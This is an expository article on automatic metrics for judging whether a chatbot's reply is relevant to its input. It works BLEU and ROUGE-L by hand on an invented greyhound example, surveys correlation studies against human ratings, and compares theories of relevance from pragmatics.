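# Measuring whether a chatbot's reply is relevant to its input: BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, MoverScore and BM25

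## How chatbot replies are scored automatically

Some chatbots serve a fixed task, such as booking a table or looking up a bus time. Others hold open-domain dialogue, which is conversation with no fixed task or topic. Developers can test a booking system by counting how often users got their table and how many turns it took. *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* (Li, Wu et al., 2021) lists task completion and dialogue length as the standard measures for such systems. Open-domain dialogue gives developers nothing comparable to count. Someone who tells a chatbot about a new dog has no goal that the chatbot can meet or miss, so developers can only judge the reply.

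People can judge chatbot replies, but their ratings are expensive and slow to collect. *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which seven teams submitted 26 systems for generating replies. The organisers paid three people to rate each reply, and because of the cost they covered only each team's main entry, on 1,000 conversations. Rating replies this way is too slow and expensive for a developer who changes a training setting in the morning and wants to know by the afternoon whether the replies improved. According to *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021), researchers usually save human ratings for the final evaluation and rely on automatic scores while choosing a model's design and settings.

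The demand for automatic scoring is older than modern chatbots. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, wanted a test for translation software that was "cheap, fast, and good". Any formula that runs on a computer is cheap and fast, but whether it is good depends on which texts it compares and whether people agree with its scores.

### Three texts and two comparisons

An automatic score for a chatbot's reply can draw on three texts: the input, the reply and the reference. The input, which papers also call the context or the query, is the last message, together with earlier turns if the developers use them. The reply is the chatbot's output. The reference is a person's reply to the same input. Researchers usually get it by cutting off a real conversation at some point and keeping the next human turn. Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015) did this with Twitter in *A Neural Network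 Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*. They gathered 127 million three-tweet exchanges from the summer of 2012, filtered them heavily, and used the third tweet of each exchange in the test set as the reference.

An invented example puts the three texts side by side, with five replies that different chatbots might give.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Input | My sister adopted a greyhound and it refuses to climb the stairs. |
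| Reference | Mine was the same until I put carpet on the steps. |
| Reply A | Try luring the greyhound up the stairs with treats. |
| Reply B | Mine was the same until I put new tyres on the car. |
| Reply C | Your sister adopted a greyhound and it refuses to climb the stairs. |
| Reply D | Poor thing, retired racers often never learned how. |
| Reply E | I don't know. |

A program can measure how similar a reply is to a reference reply, in words or in meaning. It can also compare the reply with the input and look for signs that the reply responds to it, which is much closer to what people usually mean by relevance.

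Yeh and colleagues write the general form of a score as a function *f*(*c*, *r*, *g*), where *c* is the input, *r* the reply and *g* the reference. A score is reference-free if it does not need *g*. The formulas of BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words, contain only *r* and *g*. So do those of BERTScore and MoverScore, two later scores that use a neural network to compare word meanings. If the greyhound message in the table were replaced with a question about tax returns and every other line stayed the same, none of these four scores would change. BM25, a formula from search engines, can score *r* against *c* without a reference.

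### How reference scoring reached chatbots

Chatbot researchers adopted reference comparison from machine translation, where it rests on the sensible premise that the closer a machine's translation is to a professional's, the better it is. Papineni noted that translators have to produce the references only once, and after that scoring each new system takes seconds. On translations into English from Arabic, Chinese, French and Spanish, BLEU's correlation with human judgements ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. ROUGE, which dates from 2004, applied the same idea to automatic summaries.

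In 2011, Alan Ritter and colleagues trained translation software on Twitter exchanges so that it would "translate" a post into a plausible reply. A translation score seems like a natural way to grade replies produced this way, and they used BLEU as well as human raters.

The analogy is weak because, as Sordoni and colleagues noted, the set of reasonable replies to a message is vast and extremely diverse. To address this, they collected more references. For each test exchange, they used BM25 to find similar exchanges elsewhere on Twitter, then kept the replies that people judged would also fit the test exchange. This left about 3.6 references per input. Even then, human replies scored a BLEU of only 6.08 out of 100 against the other references for the same input. Their translation-based system scored 3.21 and randomly chosen replies 0.33. These scores are low, but they are in the expected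 order. BLEU's ranking of the chatbots also matched the preferences of human raters who compared replies in pairs.

This is about the best case for reference scoring in conversation, and it depended on several human-checked references per input. Most researchers who later adopted BLEU had only one reference. Even so, many recent papers on open-domain chatbots and chatbots with an assigned personality still report BLEU, ROUGE and a related word-overlap score called F1 as their main measures, as Zhang and Traum (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*.

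### How people check the score itself

To check how good a score is, researchers collect human ratings for a batch of replies, compute the score for the same replies, and measure how closely the scores correlate with the ratings. Researchers in the field call this meta-evaluation, a term Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) use in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*.

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) ran an early and influential check of this kind on chatbots, using 20 inputs from Twitter and 20 from Ubuntu technical-support chats. Each input came with five replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, three from different chatbots and one from a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 (not appropriate or sensible given the input) to 5 (very reasonable),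 and the researchers dropped two who agreed too little with the rest. The volunteers saw the input and the reply, while BLEU and the other scores were calculated from the reply and the reference.

Researchers usually summarise the match with one of two numbers, both of which run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between ratings and scores comes to a straight line. For ratings $x_i$ with mean $\bar{x}$ and scores $y_i$ with mean $\bar{y}$, it is

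$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks (the lowest value counts as 1, the next as 2 and so on), so it depends only on the order of the values.

Suppose people rate four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an automatic score gives them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The Spearman correlation is exactly 1 because both put the replies in the same order. For Pearson, the means are 2.5 and 0.3, the numerator is 1.4 and the denominator is $\sqrt{5 \times 0.5} \approx 1.58$, which gives 0.89. Pearson is below 1 because the last score jumps by 0.7 while the ratings rise in even steps. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) notes that when a relation always rises but is not straight, Spearman is perfect and Pearson is lower. If the worst-rated reply scored 0.1 and the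 next one 0, Spearman would fall to 0.8 and Pearson to 0.82.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the usual version of BLEU, which counts runs of up to four words, had a Spearman correlation of 0.34 with the volunteers' ratings on the Twitter dataset. On the Ubuntu chats the correlation was 0.12, which chance could easily produce. To see how high a correlation could go, the researchers split the volunteers at random into two groups and compared the groups' ratings, which had a correlation of about 0.95 on both datasets.

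The 0.95 is a ceiling for averaged ratings, though, and individuals agree much less. When Zhang and Traum had two people rate replies to 20 dialogues, the Pearson correlation between the two averaged 0.44. BLEU's correlation with the same two raters averaged 0.15 and 0.02. A correlation between 0.3 and 0.4 is therefore far below the ceiling for averaged ratings, but much closer to the agreement between two individuals. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (January 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced, rated 50 samples from a collection of everyday conversations. After much work on the prompt, its ratings correlated with human ones at 0.34 for the intention behind a reply and 0.35 for its style. The researchers then trained their chatbot on two other qualities.

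A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on the data used to measure it. A 2025 competition asked teams to score whole open-domain conversations on ten qualities, and *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) describes one team's entry. The scores from its trained models correlated strongly with human ratings on the data the team had used to check them, and less strongly on new conversations.

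### Single replies and whole systems

The checks so far treat each reply as one data point, but developers often want to know which of several chatbots is better overall. To check a score for that purpose, researchers average it over all of each chatbot's replies, average the human ratings the same way, and correlate the averages, with one data point per chatbot. Gao and colleagues describe two more groupings, which compare either different systems' replies to the same input or a single system's replies to different inputs. Combined with three correlation formulas, the four groupings give twelve ways to run the check. They tried all twelve on 32 scores and six datasets, and the choice changed which scores ranked highest. Pooling all the replies and using Pearson correlation separated good scores from bad most clearly and gave the most stable rankings.

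Averaging over each system's replies removes a lot of noise, so a score that matches human ratings poorly on single replies can appear to match them very well on whole systems. In the tests by Yeh and colleagues, BLEU's Pearson correlation with human ratings on one set of personality-based chats was 0.135 for single replies and 0.841 for systems. That set contained only four systems, so even 0.841 was not statistically significant. On a Twitter set with 11 systems, the system-level correlation was −0.06. Two of their other sets had only two systems each, where the correlation must be 1 or −1 because a straight line always fits two points.

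A score that ranks systems correctly is what someone needs to decide whether this week's chatbot beats last week's. Picking the best of several candidate replies, or finding the conversations where a chatbot went wrong, requires a score that works on single replies. Scoring single replies is harder, and a good system-level figure is no evidence that a score can do it.

### Which of the five replies a person would call relevant

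Most people would pick A and D. Reply A is practical advice about the problem in the message. Reply D contains neither "greyhound" nor "stairs", but many pet greyhounds are former racing dogs that have lived in kennels, and a reader who knows this sees that the reply offers sympathy and an explanation.

Reply B matches the reference's opening almost word for word but ends by talking about a car, so it makes no sense as an answer to a story about a dog. Reply C repeats the message with "My" changed to "Your". All of it is on topic, and a generous reader might think the chatbot was checking that it understood, but it doesn't respond to anything in the message.

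Reply E is harder to place, because it would fit almost any input and is a slightly odd response to someone who has not asked a question. In Yoshino and colleagues' competition, a dummy chatbot answered every message with "I don't know what you mean." Raters gave it 2.60 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 2.99 for the best real system and 3.61 for human replies, so people mark a stock answer down, though by less than one might expect. The raters did not agree closely. Their agreement on relevance was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. A score that measures relevance should put A and D clearly above B and C, but where E belongs is debatable.

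## Relevance to the input and agreement with a reference are different properties

Agreement is how similar a reply is to the reference, in words or in meaning. Relevance is how well the reply responds to the input, regardless of the reference. Either one can therefore change while the other stays the same. Suppose the reference reply to the greyhound message had been "Has a vet looked at its legs?" instead of the line about carpet. Reply B ("Mine was the same until I put new tyres on the car.") would lose nearly all of its agreement but be just as irrelevant.

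A reply may or may not be relevant to the input, and it may or may not agree with the reference, which gives four cases. In this table, a reply disagrees with the reference if it is unlike it, even if it contradicts nothing in it.

| | Agrees with the reference | Disagrees with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant to the input** | The reference itself, or a close paraphrase | A (luring with treats), D (retired racers) |
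| **Irrelevant to the input** | B (new tyres), in wording only | C (the echo) |

Reply E, "I don't know", belongs in the right-hand column, but its row is debatable. B's cell is the troublesome one. Nine of B's twelve words also occur in the reference, while A and C share only "the" with it, E shares only "I", and D shares none. Ranking the five replies by shared wording would therefore put B, the reply about tyres, first.

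### Can agreement stand in for relevance?

Researchers who use agreement as a measure of relevance seldom argue for it, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. It needs three premises:

1. The reference is relevant to the input.
2. A reply that resembles the reference inherits its relevance.
3. A relevant reply resembles the reference.

A high agreement score is a sign of relevance if the first two assumptions hold, and a low score is a sign of irrelevance if the third does. All three are reasonable for translation, where the original sentence determines what any good translation has to mean, but less so for conversation.

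Reference replies are usually relevant to their inputs, though this depends on where they come from. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, took 100 inputs from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, and paid people online to rate the recorded replies. The raters judged 95% of them appropriate or very appropriate. Choudhary and Kawahara (2022), in *Grounding in social media*, used a rougher mix of DailyDialog, film scripts and Reddit comments. Their raters scored the recorded human replies 3.50 out of 5 for relevance, while the best chatbot scored 3.84. The researchers suspect that showing raters only a single message favoured the chatbot. That is plausible, because a real reply often depends on earlier turns or on what the speakers know about each other.

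A relevant reference can also be a poor standard because it is generic. In the competition that Yoshino and colleagues describe, the dummy chatbot with its one stock answer scored a BLEU of 2.87% against five references per input. All the submitted systems scored lower, from 1.01% to 1.83%. According to the organisers, at least one of the five references was often somewhat evasive itself, and matching that one was enough. When they cut the references to one per input, almost all the systems beat the dummy.

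The second premise is safe only when the two replies mean the same thing. Then, if one is relevant, so is the other. When they only partly resemble each other, the part that differs may be the part that answered the input. *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse* (Warstadt and Agha, 2022) gives an example in which someone asks which of three people ate the cookies. "Jane ate the cake" doesn't answer the question, but it would if "cake" were changed to "cookies". A small change can also reverse a reply's meaning without affecting its relevance. If the reference about the greyhound read "Mine was the same *after* I put carpet on the steps", carpet would no longer be the cure, but the reply would still be relevant to the message.

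*CausalScore* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which BERTScore barely separates two replies that people judged very different in relevance. A man rings about a flat and asks how much the rent is. The recorded answer is $200 a month. When people compared the replies for relevance, one chatbot's "It looks nice. Would you like to see it?" earned 2 points out of a possible 9, and another's "I don't know yet, but it's a lot of money" earned 8. BERTScore, with the recorded answer as the reference, gave them 0.846 and 0.855. The example is clear, but it is only one, and the researchers chose it to show the strengths of their own score.

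### One input, many good replies

The third premise fails worst in conversation because one input can have many good replies that differ in meaning as well as in words. Researchers call this the one-to-many property. Gupta and colleagues illustrate it with an emergency call in which the caller reports a break-in and the recorded reply is "When was this break-in?" The operator could also have asked whether anyone was hurt or whether the burglar was still inside, or promised to send someone. Good replies can even have opposite meanings. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one friend suggests a film and the recorded reply is a refusal. A chatbot that accepts enthusiastically and proposes a particular film has also replied well, but its BLEU score is 0.

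A reply can differ from a reference in wording or in meaning. Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, point out that "A heavy downpour is happening" and "There's a strong rainfall occurring" mean the same thing but share almost no words. A score that compares meanings can handle that pair, but not the replies that five language models gave, in the same paper, to a conversation about discounted tickets for a honeymoon. The five destinations were the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. Each makes sense, but if the Maldives were the reference, the other four would have to count as different answers.

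Human replies have a low BLEU on Reddit too, as Sordoni and colleagues found on Twitter. *Conversing by Reading* (Qin, Galley and colleagues, 2019) scored one human reply to each of 2,208 Reddit inputs against five others. The human replies had a BLEU of 3.13%, and the best chatbot's replies had 1.43%. When human replies score only about 3 out of 100, BLEU leaves very little room between a good reply and a bad one.

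The obvious repair, which Sordoni and colleagues tried early on, is to collect more references. Gupta and colleagues had people write four more replies to each of 6,740 inputs, and scored a chatbot's reply *y* against whichever reference in the set *R* was closest to it:

$$\text{score}(y, R) = \max_{r \in R} d(y, r)$$

Here *d* is any agreement score, such as BLEU. With several references, every score tested tracked human ratings better. But nobody can collect all the good replies to a message, so a relevant reply unlike any of the references will still score low. Adding references also weakens the first premise, as the dummy chatbot showed, because a larger set is more likely to contain a generic reply that gives other generic replies high scores.

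### What counts as responding to an input

So far, the rows of the two-by-two table are based on intuition about which replies a person would call relevant. Philosophers and linguists have tried to make that intuition precise, and their accounts differ on whether the greyhound replies are relevant, especially C and E.

Discussions of relevance usually start with the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in conversation assume they are cooperating. One rule that follows, the maxim of relation, is that a contribution should be relevant to what is going on. Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Discourse over Discourse*, apply the idea to chatbots and stress that a reply has to address what the speaker meant. If an interviewer asks "Can you give me an example of that?", the reply "Yeah" answers the literal question but doesn't give the example requested. The greyhound message is literally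 a statement, but a cooperative listener takes it as an invitation to sympathise or help. Replies A and D accept the invitation, as does the reference. Reply C is certainly related to the message, but it breaks another of Grice's maxims, that speakers should be informative enough.

In 1986 Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson replaced the assumption of cooperation with a claim about how minds work. In their relevance theory, an utterance is relevant if processing it makes a worthwhile difference to the listener's picture of the world. Other things being equal, the less effort it takes to process, the more relevant it is. On this view C is irrelevant, because it repeats the message to the person who wrote it, who already knows everything in it. Reply D takes some effort, since she has to work out that the dog probably used to race, but the explanation she gets is worth it. Reply E takes almost no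 effort to process, but it tells her almost nothing.

The trouble with relevance theory as a basis for scoring is that nobody can compute it as it stands. Dessalles (2011), in *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance*, objects that Sperber and Wilson never say how a mind carries out these computations, and he offers a formula of his own. A situation *s* is worth mentioning when it is harder to bring about than to describe:

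$$U(s) = C_w(s) - C(s) > 0$$

$C_w(s)$ is the length of the shortest account of how the world could have produced the situation *s*, and $C(s)$ is the length of the shortest description the observer could give of it. A reaction *t* is relevant if it makes the situation less surprising, $U(s \mid t) < U(s)$. D meets this definition, because never having learned to climb stairs is a simple explanation for why a dog won't climb them. The reference meets it too, since Dessalles lists remarks of the form "The same happened to me" among the reactions that reduce surprise. A doesn't, because it offers a remedy and explains nothing. Most people would call A relevant, so the definition must be incomplete.

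In a third tradition, linguists often treat a conversation as a series of questions, some spoken and some only implied, and judge each remark by its bearing on the current one, the question under discussion. In the categorical version of this theory, a remark is relevant if it rules out at least one possible answer. "It's cloudy" fails this strict test as a reply to "Is it going to rain?", as Warstadt and Agha note, because cloudy days can be wet or dry. All five greyhound replies fail too. If the implied question is why the dog refuses, D leaves every explanation open because it contains the word "often". If the question is how to get the dog upstairs, A suggests trying one thing without ruling out any others. Even the reference fails, because it is about a different dog.

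The graded version replaces ruling out with changing probabilities, and there are two standard ways to measure the change. Entropy reduction is the drop in uncertainty about the question *Q* after hearing the answer *a*:

$$H(Q) - H(Q \mid a), \quad \text{where } H(Q) = -\sum_q P(q)\log_2 P(q)$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities moved, whichever way they went:

$$\sum_q P(q \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(q \mid a)}{P(q)}$$

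Suppose the greyhound's owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the dog is hurt, so her uncertainty is 1 bit. Reply D gives her a harmless explanation, and she lowers the chance to 20%, which reduces her uncertainty to 0.72 bits. The entropy reduction is 0.28 bits, and the KL divergence is also 0.28 bits. Replies B, C and E leave her at 50%, so both measures are 0. Now suppose she had started at 80% and D brought her down to 20%. She has changed her mind but is as uncertain as before, so the entropy reduction is 0, while the KL divergence is 1.2 bits. Warstadt and Agha make the same point with a race in which the favourite suddenly falls behind.

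They also tested the theories on people. They wrote 150 short dialogues, each with a background story, a yes-or-no question and an answer, and asked participants how likely "yes" was before and after the answer and how helpful the answer was. Participants used the whole scale, which is strong evidence against the categorical theory. KL divergence predicted their judgements better than entropy reduction did. Subtracting the earlier probability from the later one worked better than either, though there is much less theory behind it.

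Another difficulty with chatbots is that many messages contain no question, so the relevance judgment depends on the question the listener infers. If that question is how to get the dog upstairs, A changes the probabilities a good deal and D hardly changes them. The reverse is true if the question is whether the dog is hurt.

Search-engine research uses a simpler notion, topical relevance, in which a text is relevant if it is about the subject of the query. *Context Does Matter* (2024) describes a study that applied topical relevance to conversations about films. Raters judged whether a recommended film fitted the genre, actor or director the user had asked for, and judged usefulness separately. For the relevance question, the researchers hid the user's reaction to the recommendation so that raters would focus on the topic.

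| Account | A (treats) | B (tyres) | C (echo) | D (racers) | E ("I don't know") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim of relation | Yes | No | Yes, but uninformative | Yes | Doubtful |
| Relevance theory | Yes | No | No | Yes, with more effort | Barely |
| Question under discussion, categorical | No | No | No | No | No |
| Question under discussion, graded | Yes, for some questions | No | No | Yes, for some questions | No |
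| Topical relevance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

B is irrelevant under every account, and none of them uses a reference to judge it. The accounts mainly disagree about C, the echo, which is as relevant as a reply can be if relevance means being on topic, but not relevant at all if it means making a difference to the person who wrote the message. This matters for any score based on the words that the reply and the input share, because shared words are evidence of topic and little else.

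### Qualities that are easy to confuse with relevance

A relevant reply can be wrong. In the conversation about the flat, a third chatbot gave the rent as $6,487,258. People still rated that reply 7 out of 9 for relevance because it addressed the question. Similarly, treats may not help a greyhound with a bad hip, but reply A would still be relevant.

Specificity is also different from relevance. When Choudhary and Kawahara tested the input "Oh god you scared me!", their chatbot replied "Ahahah! We need a fitness instructor." A simpler chatbot that didn't draw on outside text replied "Is something wrong?" The first reply is more specific but makes no sense, while the second fits the input even though it would also fit dozens of others. *MME-CRS* (2022), which describes a competition entry for scoring dialogue, notes that many replies in the test data were very specific but unrelated to the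 conversation. Reply E is at the other extreme. *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context* (2019) says that "I don't know" can be a valid response to any question, but not a useful or engaging one. Most disagreements about whether E is relevant are probably about whether relevance should include usefulness.

Coherence usually means that a reply is relevant to the earlier conversation and consistent with both that conversation and common sense, so a relevant reply can still be incoherent. Seals and Shalin give the example of an automated interviewer that asks a patient "Do you still go to therapy now?" when the patient has never been. The question is on topic, but "still" presupposes that the patient has gone to therapy, which nobody had said.

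Grounding is the use of facts from an outside document, such as a web page that the speakers are discussing. Qin and colleagues estimated it by counting the words in a reply that appear in the document but not in the conversation, excluding common words like "the". In one of their examples, the document is an article about Steve Jobs, and the last speaker has just said that he prefers Bill Gates. Their chatbot replied, "So he's the CEO of Apple." The researchers present this reply as a success, and it is grounded in the article, but it is hard to see its point as a response to someone who has just named Bill Gates.

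### What raters were asked, and what papers report

When researchers want people to rate relevance, they ask how well a reply fits the conversation. Yoshino and colleagues asked whether a reply was conversationally appropriate and relevant given the last two turns, and told raters to ignore the outside document. Qin and colleagues asked how far the content was "related to and appropriate to the conversation". Feng and colleagues asked which of two replies was "more on-topic with the immediate dialogue history". According to *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat* (2023), a later round of the competition that Yoshino and colleagues describe had separate ratings for relevance, which meant being on-topic, and appropriateness, which meant suiting the preceding dialogue. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* includes the instructions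 for a language model that rates conversations in place of a person. They define relevant answers as "related or useful to what is happening or being talked about".

A rater who follows the on-topic definition should accept the echo and reject "I don't know", while a rater judging appropriateness may well do the reverse. So two sets of human relevance ratings can differ because the questions were worded differently, though none of the questions mentions a reference.

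Papers that report automatic scores often use "relevance" to mean agreement with a reference. Qin and colleagues wrote that they measured the overall relevance of replies "given the conversational history", but they did this by comparing the replies with recorded human ones, using BLEU and two similar scores. They did warn that such scores might not suit their task. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Training for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested a new training method on several chatbots. For one chatbot, the version of BLEU that counts single words rose from 34.76 to 43.83, and they concluded that the method had improved relevance. Their human raters gave an overall preference between pairs of replies, so the only evidence for improved relevance is BLEU and an example conversation.

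The label "relevance" may come from how these papers present their results. Zhu and colleagues report one score for diversity, which rewards a chatbot for varied wording, and need a second to show that the varied replies still make sense. "Relevance" is a natural name for the second score because it describes what the researchers hope to preserve, but the score measures something narrower.

In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) had a chatbot write five replies to the same input, then threw out replies and sampled new ones until the five contradicted each other often enough. To check that the replies still suited the conversation, they used what they call "two established relevancy metrics", BLEU and BERTScore against human replies. The scores changed by an average of only 1.1% for BLEU and 0.08% for BERTScore. The new replies may have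 been as relevant as the old ones, but BERTScore also barely differed between a good answer and a useless one in the conversation about the flat, so we would expect it to stay steady whether or not they were. Stasaski and Hearst call for a check by human raters.

Choudhary and Kawahara used BLEU "for relevancy" and also had people rate relevance, so the two measures can be compared directly. Three versions of their chatbot looked up text before replying, one in Reddit comments, one in Wikipedia and one in a mixture of both. Two simpler chatbots looked up nothing. BLEU and the human ratings both ranked the Reddit version first and all three versions above the simpler chatbots. But the Wikipedia version had a higher BLEU score than the mixed version (7.14 to 6.20) and a lower human rating (3.40 to 3.62). The two measures also ranked the simpler chatbots in opposite orders. These gaps are small,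 and the researchers report significance tests only for the differences between their own versions and the simpler chatbots.

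## What BLEU and ROUGE count, and why it misleads in conversation

BLEU and ROUGE both count the words and word runs that a reply shares with the reference. They turn that count into a score between 0 and 1, which many papers multiply by 100. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand, and doing it for the five greyhound replies shows how the one about tyres scores highest.

### BLEU step by step

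BLEU starts from precision, the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so a unigram is a single word and a bigram is a pair. A plain count would be easy to cheat, because the reply "the the the" would have a precision of 3/3 against any reference that contains "the". BLEU therefore clips the count: an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. The reference about carpet contains "the" twice, so the precision drops to 2/3. If $h(k, x)$ is the number of times the n-gram $k$ occurs in the text $x$, the clipped precision of a reply $r$ against a reference $g$ is

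$$P_n = \frac{\sum_k \min\big(h(k, r),\, h(k, g)\big)}{\sum_k h(k, r)}$$

BLEU then combines the precisions for n-grams of different lengths by taking their geometric mean. Longer n-grams match less often. In an example translation from *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research*, the precisions for one to four words are 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.2, and their geometric mean is 0.42. Halving the small four-word precision lowers the score as much as halving the large one-word precision, and if any precision is zero, the whole score is zero.

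Precision alone would favour very short replies. "Mine was the same" has perfect precision against the carpet reference because every run of words in it matches. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty, which depends on the lengths $|r|$ and $|g|$ in words:

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |r| > |g| \\ e^{\,1 - |g|/|r|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a reply of four words and a reference of eleven, the penalty is $e^{-1.75}$, or about 0.17. The complete formula, where *N* is the longest run counted, is

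$$\text{BLEU-}N = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_n\Big)$$

The brevity penalty is a substitute for recall, the share of the reference that the reply covers. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* that they did not use recall itself because they wanted to score against several reference translations, each of which may use a different word for the same thing. A good translation uses one of those words, not all of them.

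BLEU was designed to score whole test sets. It adds up the matches over all the sentences before dividing, and compares total lengths in the same way, so a sentence with no matching four-word run barely lowers the score. A single short reply often has no such run, and its BLEU-4 is then 0 however well the rest matches. The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive values. One common method adds 1 to both the matches and the total for each n-gram length above one word, and another replaces a zero match count with a tiny constant.

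### ROUGE-L and word order

ROUGE is a family of scores for automatic summaries, and the "RO" stands for "Recall-Oriented" (*ROUGE*, 2004). The simplest counts shared n-grams much as BLEU does, but divides by the number of n-grams in the reference. That suits summaries, where leaving out the main point is a serious fault.

Tests on chatbots usually use ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest common subsequence: the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. A program finds its length by filling in a table. Let $L(i, j)$ be the length of the longest common subsequence of the reply's first *i* words and the reference's first *j* words, with $L = 0$ if either is empty. Then

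$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} L(i-1, j-1) + 1 & \text{if reply word } i \text{ equals reference word } j \\ \max\big(L(i-1,j),\, L(i,j-1)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last cell holds the length *L* for the full texts. Precision is $L/|r|$ and recall is $L/|g|$. The F-score combines them, and with equal weight on both (F1) it simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{|r| + |g|}$$

### The five replies scored

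After removing capitals and punctuation, the reference has eleven words: "mine was the same until i put carpet on the steps". Reply B is "mine was the same until i put new tyres on the car". Nine of its twelve words match, including both uses of "the", so its unigram precision is 9/12. It has eleven bigrams, of which the first six and "on the" match, for a bigram precision of 7/11. B is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty, and its BLEU-2 is

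$$\sqrt{\tfrac{9}{12} \times \tfrac{7}{11}} \approx 0.69$$

For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence is "mine was the same until i put on", which has nine words, so the F1 is $18/23 \approx 0.78$. The words "new tyres" interrupt the sequence, but ROUGE-L doesn't require matching words to be adjacent.

Reply A, "try luring the greyhound up the stairs with treats", shares only its two uses of "the" with the reference. Its unigram precision is 2/9. No bigram matches, so its BLEU-2 without smoothing is 0. The longest common subsequence is "the the", which gives an F1 of $4/20 = 0.20$.

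| Reply | Unigram precision | Bigram precision | Brevity penalty | BLEU-2 | BLEU-2, adding 1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (treats) | 2/9 | 0/8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| B (tyres) | 9/12 | 7/11 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| C (echo) | 1/12 | 0/11 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| D (racers) | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E ("I don't know") | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The irrelevant reply scores far higher than the others on both metrics. Unsmoothed BLEU-2 gives the other four replies 0. With smoothing, A comes second, but only because it contains "the" twice. D, which most people would call a good reply, is last in every column that ranks the replies.

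Short replies made of common words score well on precision. Reply E, "I don't know", has a higher unigram precision than A because one of its three words, "I", is in the reference. Only the brevity penalty lowers E's score in BLEU. ROUGE-L has no such penalty, and E scores above both C and D. Recall favours long replies. A chatbot that recited the carpet reference and then talked about tyres for three more sentences would have perfect recall. Recall also penalises a reply for leaving out what the reference contains, which makes little sense in conversation because a good reply to the greyhound message need not mention carpet.

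Zhang and Traum give two invented examples, one in which a bad reply scores too high and one in which a good reply scores too low. In the first, the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year" and the chatbot's reply is the same sentence with "No" in place of "Yes". The reply contradicts itself, yet it scores 89.32 out of 100 for BLEU and 88.89 for ROUGE-L. With the comma and full stop counted as words, the sentence has eleven, and changing the first one removes exactly one matching n-gram of each length. The four precisions used in BLEU are therefore 10/11, 9/10, 8/9 and 7/8. Their product is 7/11, and the fourth root of that is 0.893. In the second example, the reference is a statement that the speaker enjoys visiting Disney World annually, and the reply, "Yeah, we go there every year — it's my favorite trip", scores 3.09 for BLEU and 0 for ROUGE-L.

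### How the scores compare with people's ratings

Measuring how often a score fails requires ratings of real replies, because invented examples only show that it can fail. The usual starting point is still the study by Liu and colleagues, who calculated nine scores for the 100 rated replies from Twitter and the 100 from Ubuntu. The scores included BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, a translation score that also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word.

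The remaining three scores use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. The embedding average compares the means of the two texts' word embeddings. Greedy matching pairs each word with the closest word in the other text. Vector extrema keeps only the most extreme value in each position, on the assumption that common words have less extreme values.

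| Score | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman | Ubuntu, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
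| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

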